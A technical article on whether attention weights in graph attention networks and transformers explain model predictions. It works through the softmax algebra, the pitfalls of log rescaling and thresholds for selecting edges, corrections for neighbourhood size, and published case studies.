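# Attention weights as a measure of which inputs matter, and whether they explain a model's predictions

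## Attention weights, graph edges and what a faithful explanation is

Attention is an operation in a neural network that combines many pieces of information into one, giving each piece a share called its attention weight. The model computes new weights for every input, and anyone who can run the model can read them. A large weight looks like a sign of importance, so researchers and engineers have long used attention weights to show which words in a text, regions of an image or links in a graph a prediction relied on. Since 2019 they have disagreed about whether the weights show this.

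### Classifiers, tokens and graphs

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A text classifier cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The layers of the network then update these vectors in turn, so that each token's vector comes to carry information about the other tokens. The last layer uses the updated vectors to compute a probability for each category.

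Other data come as a graph, a set of nodes with edges between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. A common test case is Cora, a dataset whose nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and whose edges are the 5,429 citations between them. Each node starts with a vector of 1,433 numbers that records the words in the paper. The classifier has to assign each paper to one of seven topics.

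A graph neural network does this by passing information along the edges. Each node repeatedly combines its own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors, so after k rounds it has received information from nodes up to k steps away (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). Each edge runs from the node that sends information to the node that receives it, and an undirected citation counts as two edges, one each way. A node's neighbourhood is the set of all nodes that send information to it, which in many models includes the node itself.

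The simplest graph networks take a plain average over the neighbourhood. Attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one.

### One attention layer

Take a node i and its neighbourhood. For each edge from a node j to node i, the model computes an attention score, e_ij, from the current vectors of the two nodes. The score is a single number and can be positive or negative. A function called the softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

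α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The sum in the denominator runs over every node k in the neighbourhood of i. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of all edges into node i sum to 1. The layer then computes its output for node i:

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The value vector v_j is the content that node j sends. It is usually the node's current vector multiplied by a learned matrix.

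Suppose three nodes send information to node i, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores would not change the weights, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But if a fourth node with a score of 2 joins the neighbourhood, the first node's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.40, even though that node and its edge haven't changed. An attention weight is a share within one neighbourhood, so a weight of 0.1 is an equal share if there are ten senders but a very small one if there are two.

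Most models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel in the same layer. Each head has its own learned matrices and therefore its own scores, weights and value vectors. An edge in such a model has many attention weights, so drawing it as a single line requires a rule for merging them.

### The score in a graph attention network

Architectures differ mainly in how they compute the score. The graph attention network, or GAT, comes from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*. Its score is

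e_ij = LeakyReLU(aᵀ [W h_i ‖ W h_j])

where h_i and h_j are the current vectors of the two nodes and W is a learned matrix. The sign ‖ means that the two results stand end to end as one long vector, and the product with a, a learned vector, reduces this to a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, in this case to a fifth of their size. The value vector is W h_j. For Cora, Veličković and colleagues used eight heads in the first layer and one in the second, so every edge carries nine attention weights. They describe the score as the importance of node j's features to node i. The formula itself guarantees only a share in a sum.

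The GAT score also has a limitation that bears on how to read it. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, split the vector a into two halves and rewrote the score as

e_ij = LeakyReLU(a₁ᵀ W h_i + a₂ᵀ W h_j)

The term with h_i is the same for every sender in the neighbourhood. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the ranking of the senders depends only on the term with h_j. If a head gives paper A more weight than paper B in one neighbourhood, it does so in every neighbourhood that contains both. The receiving node can only make the distribution sharper or flatter. A high weight in a GAT head therefore reflects the sender in general much more than its relevance to the particular receiver.

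Brody and colleagues built a small lookup task in which each receiving node has to find the one sender with a matching letter. A GAT with a single head could not fit even the training data. Their revised model, GATv2, solved the task completely. It changes the order of operations to

e_ij = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W [h_i ‖ h_j])

which allows each receiver to have its own ranking.

### Transformers as graph networks

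The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, performs the same operation on tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined its score as

e_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here the query q_i and the key k_j are learned linear transformations of the vectors of tokens i and j, and both have dimension d. The softmax and the weighted sum of value vectors are the same as above.

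A sentence comes with no edges, so by default every token receives information from every token, including itself. In models that generate text, however, a token must not receive information from later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores for forbidden pairs to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these pairs get zero weight, as if they had no edge. The edges of a transformer are therefore all the permitted pairs of tokens.

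*Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) matches the parts of a transformer layer to those of a graph neural network. The message from j to i is j's value vector times its attention weight, the aggregation is the sum of these messages, and the rest of the layer updates the node. A transformer is then a graph network on a fully connected graph, and a GAT is a transformer that restricts attention to neighbourhoods. The equivalence applies to the message passing but not to the scoring function, since Joshi writes the GAT score as a dot product and the original GAT uses the additive formula above.

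Seen this way, a transformer's attention weights can be treated as a graph that the model has discovered. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) explicitly takes this view, claiming that training teaches a transformer to let token i attend strongly to token j exactly when a well-designed graph would have a strong edge from j to i. This is an interpretation that the equations do not establish. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the token's old vector and then processes the sum with a small network, so part of what reaches the next layer has not passed through any attention weight.

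Much of the dispute concerns an older and simpler kind of model than the transformer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the early papers studied text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads the words in order. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) used models of this type. The recurrent network produces one vector per word, attention merges these into one summary vector, and a final layer makes the prediction from the summary. As a graph, this is one receiving node with an edge from each word. There is only one set of weights, so none have to be combined across heads or layers, which makes this the easiest case for reading attention as an explanation. Results from these models may not carry over to a transformer with dozens of heads.

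### How the weights came to serve as explanations

Researchers have read attention weights as a measure of importance since the mechanism first appeared. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention so that a translation model would not have to compress a whole sentence into one vector. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The bright squares mostly followed the diagonal, but reversed direction where French reverses the English word order: for "European Economic Area", the model put its weight on "Area" when it produced "zone". They took the plots to show which source positions mattered more to the model's output for each word.

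A year later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) described an image-captioning model in *Show, Attend and Tell*. The model divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid and computes a weight for each location every time it produces a word. When enlarged and blurred, the weights appear as a bright patch over the photograph. The patches often fell on the object that the word named, and when a caption was wrong, people could use them to guess why. Xu and colleagues presented this as an extra layer of interpretability. The transformer paper likewise listed as a side benefit that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models". Later studies found heads whose weights followed grammatical relations. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), these findings strengthened the impression that attention heads have functions people can interpret.

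Graph researchers adopted the practice, but showed the weights on a graph's edges instead of in heatmaps. Veličković and colleagues plotted the Cora papers with edge thickness showing the attention weights, summed over eight heads and both directions. They wrote that interpreting the weights properly would require knowledge of the subject matter, and left this to future work. Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Understand Graph Attention Network*, a tutorial for the software library DGL, colours the edges of a Cora subgraph by weight and then checks how much the weights differ. On Cora, the weights within neighbourhoods are close to uniform, and GAT beats a network without attention by less than two percentage points. On a dataset of protein interactions, the weights are sharply concentrated. A colour scale that runs from the smallest weight to the largest makes some edges look dark in either case,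 so the colours don't show how much the weights differ. The same problem arises when practitioners rescale weights before applying a threshold.

Doubts also appeared early. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights in translation models with the word pairings of a conventional alignment program. It reported that attention can pair words in ways that match neither the program nor human intuition, even when the model translates well.

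### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can lack either property, and much of the early literature did not distinguish between them. A set of selected words or edges is faithful if the prediction depended on them.

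They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model made its forecast. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model works. An explanation that helps users is therefore not necessarily faithful. Human approval doesn't prove faithfulness either, since people who could already tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

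The gap also appears in real models. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports about 700 human comparisons between a sentiment model with specially trained attention and one without. People judged the trained attention better in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary attention better in 18.0%, with the rest draws. But finding the most influential word using the trained weights took about 17 probes, worse than a random baseline. The weights looked better to people after training but were still a poor guide to what changed the prediction.

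Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attention has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc explainer, a separate method that scores the inputs of a finished model. Some researchers had considered attention "inherently interpretable", as if being part of the model exempted it from testing, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat that as a claim that needs testing too. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems right, and it makes a single counterexample less damaging than it might appear.

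### Three claims under one word

People who say that attention explains a prediction may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the weight α_ij is how much of node j's message goes into the sum at node i. This is true by construction, but the size of node j's contribution also depends on its value vector. For example, if the three senders in the earlier example, with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have one-number value vectors of 0.1, 3 and −1, they contribute about 0.07, 0.7 and −0.09 to the sum, so the sender with the largest weight contributes the least in absolute size.

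A stronger claim is that inputs with larger weights have a larger effect on the model's output. Jain and Wallace observed that much of the literature assumed highly weighted inputs were responsible for the output, but that no one had formally evaluated this assumption. It can fail because value vectors differ in size, and because later layers can amplify or cancel a contribution. It can also fail because the vector at a word's position already contains information about other words by the time attention is applied, so a weight on that position is not quite a weight on the word there. Bahdanau and colleagues noted this about their own model, in which each position's vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) likewise describes attention layers as providing mixtures of the effects of input tokens.

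The strongest claim is that the weights explain why the model made its prediction. Ranking the inputs correctly by importance is not enough for this. In a review that calls a film "not bad", both words may matter a great deal to the prediction, but a ranking can show this without showing that "not" reverses "bad". *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* ties the claim to the counterfactual that if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different too. The counterfactual fails if very different weights can produce the same prediction. The 2019 exchange of papers debated whether they can and whether it matters. In that exchange, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) answered that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

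Researchers still dispute whether attention weights rank inputs by importance and whether they give the reasons for a model's prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and the review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still lists the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an open research question. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats attention weights as correlational observations, useful for forming hypotheses that must then be tested by intervening on the model.

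If someone keeps only the edges with the highest weights, what matters is whether the weights rank edges by their effect on the prediction. The selection can be useful even if the weights never reveal the model's reasons, but it has little value if the discarded edges affect the prediction as much as the ones kept.

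## From attention weights to selected edges: logarithm, rescaling and threshold

To turn attention weights into a short list of edges, practitioners choose a layer, merge the weights of its heads, take logarithms, rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, and keep the edges above a threshold τ. This sequence combines steps that published studies use separately. Most of the steps require a choice, and some of these choices determine how many edges are kept regardless of what the model has learned.

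### Choosing a layer

First-layer weights are the easiest to interpret, because the vectors they multiply still each describe a single node. From the second layer on, the weight on the edge from j to i multiplies a vector that describes both j and the nodes around it.

*SHIELD* (Sehra, Ruf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only one GAT layer. Its nodes are cells in tissue images, and its edges join nearby cells. One dataset covers about 1.5 million cells from 15 people with liver cancer, and the model has to distinguish healthy liver, tumour rim and tumour core. With a single layer, every weight refers to two actual cells, whose types the researchers can look up afterwards. The one-layer model was also more accurate than a three-layer GAT, although Sehra and colleagues suspect this is partly because larger models are harder to tune.

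Other researchers use two attention layers and must decide how to treat the second. *Decoding positive selection in Mycobacterium tuberculosis with phylogeny-guided graph attention models* (Wang, Campino and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first layer's weights. CEFCON, a program described in *Deciphering driver regulators of cell fate decisions from single-cell transcriptomics data* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2023), takes a weighted average of the two layers, counting both equally by default. The average is convenient, but it mixes weights based on single genes with weights based on genes and their neighbours. Attention rollout, a method for deeper models, multiplies the weights of successive layers instead.

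### Merging the heads

The tuberculosis study averages each edge's weights across heads. *An Explainable Geometric-Weighted Graph Attention Network for Identifying Functional Networks* (Nerrise, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the largest weight, in a two-head model that predicts how badly Parkinson's disease affects a person's walking.

Averaging an edge's weights across heads and taking their maximum can rank edges in opposite orders. Suppose nodes A, B and C send information to the same receiver, with weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 in one head and 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 in the other. B has the highest average (0.35, against 0.325 for A and C) but the lowest maximum (0.35, against 0.60). The maximum makes sense if heads specialise, since an edge that has a large weight in only one head can still rank first. But the maximum also tends to rise with the number of heads, because each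 additional head is another chance of a large weight.

Taking logarithms before averaging across heads, rather than after, can also change which edges are selected. The average of the logarithms is the logarithm of the weights' geometric mean, which is small if even one head gives the edge a small weight. For example, an edge with weights of 0.60 and 0.01 in two heads has a higher ordinary average than an edge with 0.25 in both (0.305 against 0.25), but a much lower geometric mean (0.08 against 0.25). The order makes no difference when the maximum across heads is used instead of the average.

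### What the logarithm does

Attention weights can span several orders of magnitude, and on a linear scale most of them then look like zero. The logarithm spreads them out. For a single head, it also undoes most of the softmax:

log α_ij = e_ij − log Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The first term is the attention score. The second term is the same for every edge into node i, so the difference between the log weights of two such edges is exactly the difference between their scores.

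The log of an edge's attention weight is its score minus a normalizing term, the log of the sum of the exponentiated scores at the receiving node. This term doesn't cancel when comparing edges into different nodes. Suppose one node receives edges with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and another receives three edges with a score of 4 each. The term is about 2.41 for the first node and 5.10 for the second. The log weights are then −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 at the first node and −1.10 for all three edges at the second, so an edge with a score of 4 ranks below an edge with a score of 2.

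The raw scores aren't comparable between receivers either. Adding a constant to all the scores at a node doesn't change the softmax's output, so their overall level is arbitrary. In a transformer, for instance, adding the same vector to every key shifts all the scores at a given token by the same amount and leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Rescaling and the threshold

Min-max rescaling turns the log weights into numbers between 0 and 1:

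s_ij = (log α_ij − log α_min) / (log α_max − log α_min)

Here α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest weights in the set. An edge passes if s_ij is at least τ. Multiplying out and removing the logarithms gives an equivalent rule for the weights themselves:

α_ij ≥ α_max^τ · α_min^(1−τ)

Without the logarithm, the rule would be

α_ij ≥ τ · α_max + (1−τ) · α_min

The log rule puts the cutoff at a weighted geometric mean of the two extremes, and the linear rule puts it at the corresponding arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so for the same τ the log rule keeps at least as many edges as the linear rule. The base of the logarithm does not affect which edges are kept.

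Both rules select edges in order of weight, from largest to smallest, and differ only in the cutoff. The logarithm therefore adds no information about which edges matter, and lowering τ in the linear rule could produce the same selection.

In a neighbourhood with weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and with τ set to 0.5, the log rule puts the cutoff at √(0.70 × 0.03), or about 0.145, and keeps two edges. The linear rule puts it at 0.365 and keeps one. Adding a fifth edge with a weight of 0.0001 leaves the other weights practically unchanged but lowers the log rule's cutoff to about 0.008, so all four original edges pass.

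| Attention weight | Linear rescaling | Log rescaling | Log rescaling with the fifth edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | – | – | 0.00 |

The fifth edge carries almost no information to the receiver, yet adding it doubles the number of selected edges. The linear cut falls only slightly, from 0.365 to 0.350.

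The largest weight can also distort the selection. Sehra and colleagues excluded the connection from each node to itself because these self-connections received a disproportionate share of the attention. Suppose a node's self-connection has a weight of 0.90 and its three neighbours have weights of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. With the self-connection included, the log rule with τ = 0.5 sets the cutoff at 0.095 and selects no neighbours. Without it, the cutoff drops to 0.026 and the strongest neighbour is selected.

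Within a single neighbourhood, the combination of logarithm and rescaling has a stranger property. Substituting the formula for log α_ij into the formula for s_ij gives

s_ij = (e_ij − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

where e_min and e_max are the lowest and highest scores. The softmax has disappeared, and with it all information about how concentrated the attention is. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 give weights of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, which is practically a plain average. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give more than 99.99% of the weight to the first sender. Both sets rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0, so any threshold selects the same edges in both.

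Linear rescaling also loses information about how concentrated the weights are, though less of it. In *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction*, El-Masry, Monem and colleagues (2025) use it to colour the bonds of drug molecules. Their model predicts a continuous quantity, the concentration at which a drug halves a biological activity. After training, they extract the GAT weights, rescale them to between 0 and 1, and colour the bonds from dark blue to yellow. They interpret the yellow bonds as more informative for the prediction. As with the coloured edges of the Cora graph, though, the colours don't show whether the weights differ by a factor of 1.1 or 1,000. If all the weights are equal, the rescaling formula divides by zero.

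### Zero weights and the added constant

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single zero weight breaks the rescaling. The softmax gives every edge a positive weight in theory, but a computer rounds very small numbers to zero. With 16-bit numbers, this happens once a score is about 17 below the highest score in the neighbourhood. The forbidden pairs of a transformer also have zero weight, and some models replace the softmax with a function that sets small weights to zero.

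A common remedy is to add a small constant ε to every weight before taking the logarithm. A zero weight then becomes log ε, the lowest value in the set, so ε replaces α_min in the rule. Although ε is added only to keep the logarithm defined, its size can therefore determine how many edges count as important. With a largest weight of 0.70 and τ = 0.5, the cut is about 0.008 if ε is 10⁻⁴, about 0.00008 if it is 10⁻⁸, and less than 0.000001 if it is 10⁻¹². Keeping the cut at 0.145 with ε = 10⁻⁸ would require raising τ from 0.5 to 0.91.

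Forbidden pairs aren't edges, so they can be left out before rescaling. Rounding can be avoided by computing the log weights directly from the scores, using the formula above. This doesn't work for exact zeros from a different attention function, where it seems simpler to treat the zero as a cut the model has already made and skip the logarithm.

A large constant inside the logarithm has the opposite effect. CEFCON uses ln(1 + x) to score genes by the total attention on their edges, so that a gene with no attention scores 0 rather than minus infinity. A threshold rule using ln(1 + x) would cut the four weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 at 0.323 and keep one edge, much like the linear rule. As the constant grows from zero, the log rule gradually approaches the linear one.

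### Correcting for neighbourhood size

Practitioners also have to decide which edges to rescale together. If they rescale each neighbourhood separately, every node keeps its strongest incoming edge, even where the model is close to a plain average, and loses its weakest unless all the weights are equal. If they rescale the whole graph at once, edges into different nodes are compared with each other, and the size of each neighbourhood affects which edges are selected.

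If a node has two neighbours that the model weights equally, each gets a weight of 0.5. If another node has 50 neighbours and one gets ten times the weight of each of the other 49, that neighbour's weight is 10/59, or about 0.17. A threshold of 0.3 therefore keeps both of the first node's edges and discards the second node's most heavily weighted edge. Taking logarithms and rescaling can't fix this, since neither changes the order of the weights.

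Multiplying each weight by the number of neighbours n_i gives 1.0 for the two equal edges and 8.5 for the strong one. The formula shows why:

n_i α_ij = exp(e_ij) / [(1/n_i) Σ_k exp(e_ik)]

The sum in the softmax has become an average, so the corrected weight measures an edge relative to the average edge into the same node. A value of 1 means the edge gets an equal share of the attention, whatever the size of the neighbourhood.

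CEFCON applies this correction to gene networks. It starts from a general network of gene interactions and measurements of gene activity in single cells, and tries to identify the interactions that operate while a particular kind of cell develops. Its graph network trains without labels, by learning to distinguish the real data from a version with the measurements shuffled among the genes. In each layer, one set of attention weights covers the genes that regulate a given gene, and another covers the genes it regulates. Wang and colleagues multiply each weight by the number of neighbours in that direction, average the results over both directions and both layers, and keep the top-ranked edges, up to an average of eight per gene.

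The scores in CEFCON lie between 0 and 1, so a softmax applied to them directly could give one neighbour at most 2.7 times the weight of another. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the scores by 0.25 first, which raises the limit to about 55. They also multiply each score by a factor that reflects how much the sending gene's activity changes during development, so a high weight partly results from what the designers already considered important.

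Wang and colleagues compared the selected edges with interactions that laboratory experiments had found in seven cell lineages. CEFCON's area under the precision-recall curve, which covers the whole ranking, was 64% higher than the next-best method's. But on the reference networks for mouse embryonic and blood stem cells, its early precision, which covers only the top of the ranking, was comparable to that of edges drawn at random from the starting network. Wang and colleagues think this is because those reference networks are at least as dense as the starting network, which leaves little room to improve on chance. The comparison tests whether the edges match known biology, not whether the model's output depends on them.

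*GOAT* (Jeong, Koo and colleagues, 2023) combines the same correction with a fixed threshold. Its classifier has to distinguish eosinophilic asthma, a subtype that involves a particular kind of white blood cell, from other asthma, using data from 300 people with asthma in Korea. Each patient is a graph of genes, with measurements of gene activity, DNA methylation and protein levels at every node. *GOAT* multiplies the attention weight of each gene pair by the number of neighbours and keeps the genes in pairs with a value above 1. The selection includes *CTNNB1* and *JUN*, two genes that regulate other genes. Their activity levels alone don't distinguish the subtypes, so a standard comparison of one gene at a time would have missed them.

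A threshold of 1 has a clear meaning, unlike a τ of 0.5 on rescaled logarithms, but it is easy to exceed. Corrected weights average 1 in every neighbourhood, so at least one edge exceeds 1 unless all the weights are equal. With four neighbours weighted 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the first has a corrected weight of 1.04 and passes.

Jeong and colleagues judged the selected genes by how well a separate, simpler classifier could use them to predict new patients' subtypes. They report better results on average than with four existing methods. This is good evidence that the genes carry information about the subtype, but weaker evidence for the attention step, because an earlier stage had already narrowed the candidates to genes linked to the disease. It does not show whether the original model relied on the selected pairs.

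The correction offsets the advantage that raw weights give to edges in small neighbourhoods, but it tends to fill the top of the ranking with edges from large ones. A corrected weight can't exceed the number of neighbours, so an edge into a node with two neighbours can reach at most 2. If the weights there are 0.99 and 0.01, the stronger edge gets 1.98. That is far below the 8.5 in the neighbourhood of 50, even though the ratio between the weights is 99 to 1 in the small neighbourhood and only 10 to 1 in the large one.

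Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz (2026, *Attention Graphons*) measured both effects in graph transformers, where every node receives information from every node, so the neighbourhood is as large as the graph. When they took a model trained on 32-node graphs and ran it on graphs of up to 256 nodes, the average weight fell from 0.031 to 0.0039. This would have happened with any model, because the average is always one divided by the number of nodes. Multiplying each weight by the number of nodes kept the average at 1. On another dataset, however, the largest weight corrected this way grew from 90 to 681 as the graphs grew from 128 to 1,024 nodes, while the largest absolute score rose only from 42 to 53.

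For this reason they analyse the scores before the softmax. They average the scores of the two directions between each pair of nodes, subtract the average score over all the graphs in the analysis, and apply the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result looks like the output of min-max rescaling but doesn't depend on the extremes, so one tiny weight can't raise all the others. In the experiment with up to 256 nodes, the average value stayed between 0.500 and 0.514.

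Deberaldini Netto and colleagues tested whether attention patterns settle into a stable form as graphs grow, and the results of their main experiments were consistent with this on every dataset except a collection of Reddit discussions. They did not set out to select edges, and their method would need some changes to do so. Their values still include the arbitrary level of the scores at each receiver, although this level has no effect on the prediction. They also found that the approach fails when a model restricts attention to the edges of a sparse graph, as a GAT does. The values then shrink towards zero on average as the graph grows, and the stability test passes for that reason alone.

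### Fixed numbers, shares and averages

One can fix the number of edges in advance instead of setting a threshold. Nerrise and colleagues do this with brain scans of 35 people with Parkinson's disease. The nodes are 165 brain regions, and each edge carries the correlation between the activity of two regions. For each edge, they take the larger of the two heads' weights and average it over all the people with the same severity of walking problems. They then keep the L largest averages and set the rest to zero. Every region is connected to every other, so all neighbourhoods are the same size and the weights need no correction for it.

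The maps show fewer connections within the cerebellar and visual networks for people with mild, moderate or severe problems than for those with slight ones, which agrees with earlier imaging research. However, three of the four groups have only four people each. If L is the same for every group, the total number of edges is too, so a loss in one part of the brain has to appear as a gain somewhere else. The maps can therefore show a shift in attention but not an overall weakening of connections.

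A fixed number of edges also says nothing about how much attention the discarded edges had. The tuberculosis study by Wang and colleagues measures this with the top-k attention mass:

TAM(k) = (sum of the weights of the top fraction k of edges) / (sum of all weights)

The nodes in this study are 1,000 samples of the bacterium, and the edges join samples that are at most seven branching points apart in its family tree. Each graph marks the samples that carry one mutation. The model classifies the mutation either as neutral or as one that spread because it helped the bacteria, for instance by making them resistant to a drug. For a well-known mutation that causes resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin, the top 10% of edges held 65.6% of the attention. Wang and colleagues take such concentration as a sign that the model focuses on the informative parts of the tree.

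The 65.6% needs a baseline, and a fair one would be the share that equal weights produce on the same graph. Attention can look concentrated even when every node divides it equally among its senders. Suppose ten nodes have one sender each and another ten have nine each. With equal weights, the 100 edges have a total weight of 20. The top 10% are the ten edges with a weight of 1, and they hold half of the attention.

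In the tuberculosis graphs, each node's first-layer vector is a single digit that records whether the sample has the mutation. The score of an edge depends on two such digits and a distance from one to seven, so each head can produce at most 28 different scores for pairs of samples. All other variation in the weights comes from the size and make-up of the neighbourhoods.

Another selection rule could keep the smallest number of edges that together hold a set share of the attention in a neighbourhood, say 85%. This would keep two edges if the weights were 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and all three if they were almost equal, at 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Unlike the log rule, it depends on how concentrated the attention is, and an extra edge with a tiny weight has almost no effect on it.

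Sehra and colleagues select pairs of cell types instead of individual edges. They average the attention weights over all edges from cells of one type to cells of another, and ignore pairs that account for less than 1% of a cell type's connections. This cut-off depends on how common a pair is, not on its attention weights. In the liver data, the averages were high between macrophages and MAIT cells, two kinds of immune cell, in healthy tissue and at the tumour's rim. Earlier experiments had pointed to this pairing. In pancreas tissue, they found strong attention between T cells and the insulin-producing β cells at the onset of type 1 diabetes, but none in people who had had the disease for years and had hardly any β cells left.

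These averages don't correct for neighbourhood size. A cell in sparse tissue has few neighbours and therefore large weights, so two cell types that are neighbours mostly in sparse tissue can get a high average for that reason alone. Sehra and colleagues compared their scores with how often the cell types occur near each other, which is a useful check but doesn't rule out this effect. They warn that the scores don't imply a causal relationship or actual communication between cells, and recommend treating the scores as hypotheses for further experiments.

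## Mathematical analysis of a single attention layer

Selecting edges by attention weight ignores the content each edge carries. A few lines of algebra show how much this matters in a model with a single attention layer.

### Contribution, derivative and removal

Take a classifier with one head, one receiving node and a linear final layer. The class score, which the model later converts into a probability, is then the product of the layer's output with some vector w. Write u_j = w · v_j for neighbour j's value vector projected on the class score. The class score itself is

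ū = Σ_j α_j u_j

and neighbour j contributes α_j u_j to it.

Now raise the attention score e_j slightly and keep the value vectors fixed. The softmax increases α_j at a rate of α_j(1 − α_j) and decreases every other weight α_k at a rate of α_j α_k. Adding up the effects gives

∂ū/∂e_j = α_j(u_j − ū)

If edge j disappears altogether, the softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − α_j so that they sum to 1 again. The class score becomes (ū − α_j u_j)/(1 − α_j), which is a change of

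α_j(ū − u_j)/(1 − α_j)

Both formulas multiply the attention weight by the distance between u_j and the average ū, so an edge has no effect when u_j equals ū, however large its weight.

Suppose two neighbours have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and u values of 0.1 and 2.0. The class score is 0.48.

| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| u | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Contribution to the class score | 0.08 | 0.40 |
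| Derivative with respect to the attention score | −0.304 | 0.304 |
| Change when the edge is removed | +1.52 | −0.38 |

The first neighbour has four times the weight of the second but contributes a fifth as much. Removing it raises the class score by 1.52, so its large weight doesn't mean that it supports the class. Removing it does have a larger effect than removing the second neighbour, so the attention weights rank the two edges correctly by the size of the removal effect but incorrectly by contribution. The derivatives for the two edges are tied.

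With two neighbours, the removal effects simplify to α_1(u_2 − u_1) and α_2(u_1 − u_2), so attention always ranks their sizes correctly. With three neighbours, the ranking can be wrong. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and u values of 1, 3 and −1 give a class score of 1. Removing the second edge lowers the score to 0.5 and removing the third raises it to 1.5, but removing the first, which has the largest weight, leaves the score unchanged.

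Attention weights rank contributions correctly if all the u values have the same magnitude, or if the weights differ by larger factors than the u values do. The effect of removing an edge depends on its weight and on how far its u value is from the average. If one edge has ten times the weight of another, the second edge's u value must be more than ten times as far from the average for its removal to matter more. Large differences in weight are therefore fairly safe to interpret, but small ones are not. These results are exact only when the final layer is linear. With further layers on top, the derivative still holds if w is the local gradient of the class score, but the removal formula becomes an approximation.

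### Vector norms and attention sinks

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring each edge by the length of the vector it adds to the sum. Unlike the projection u_j, this length does not depend on the class. It equals the attention weight times the length of the value vector, once that vector has been multiplied by the head's output matrix.

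They applied it to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, using 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. Within a head, the vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so the correction is modest for most tokens. It is larger for a few tokens that get very large weights, such as the separator, which marks the end of each passage and has no meaning of its own. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separators' large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out, so they contributed little.

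Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words almost entirely through shorter vectors, which a plot of the attention weights would not show.

An attention sink is a token that receives large weights but passes on little information. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, the only one that every token can attend to. One explanation is that softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't give every token a weight of zero when it has nothing useful to add. It can get almost the same result by putting most of the weight on a token with a very short value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret attention to BERT's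 separator tokens this way.

Edge selection can keep a sink and drop the tokens that produce the class score. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.90 and a u value of 0, and two other tokens have weights of 0.06 and 0.04 and u values of 2 and 1. With τ = 0.5, the log rule's cutoff is about 0.19, so it selects only the sink, which contributes nothing to the class score of 0.16.

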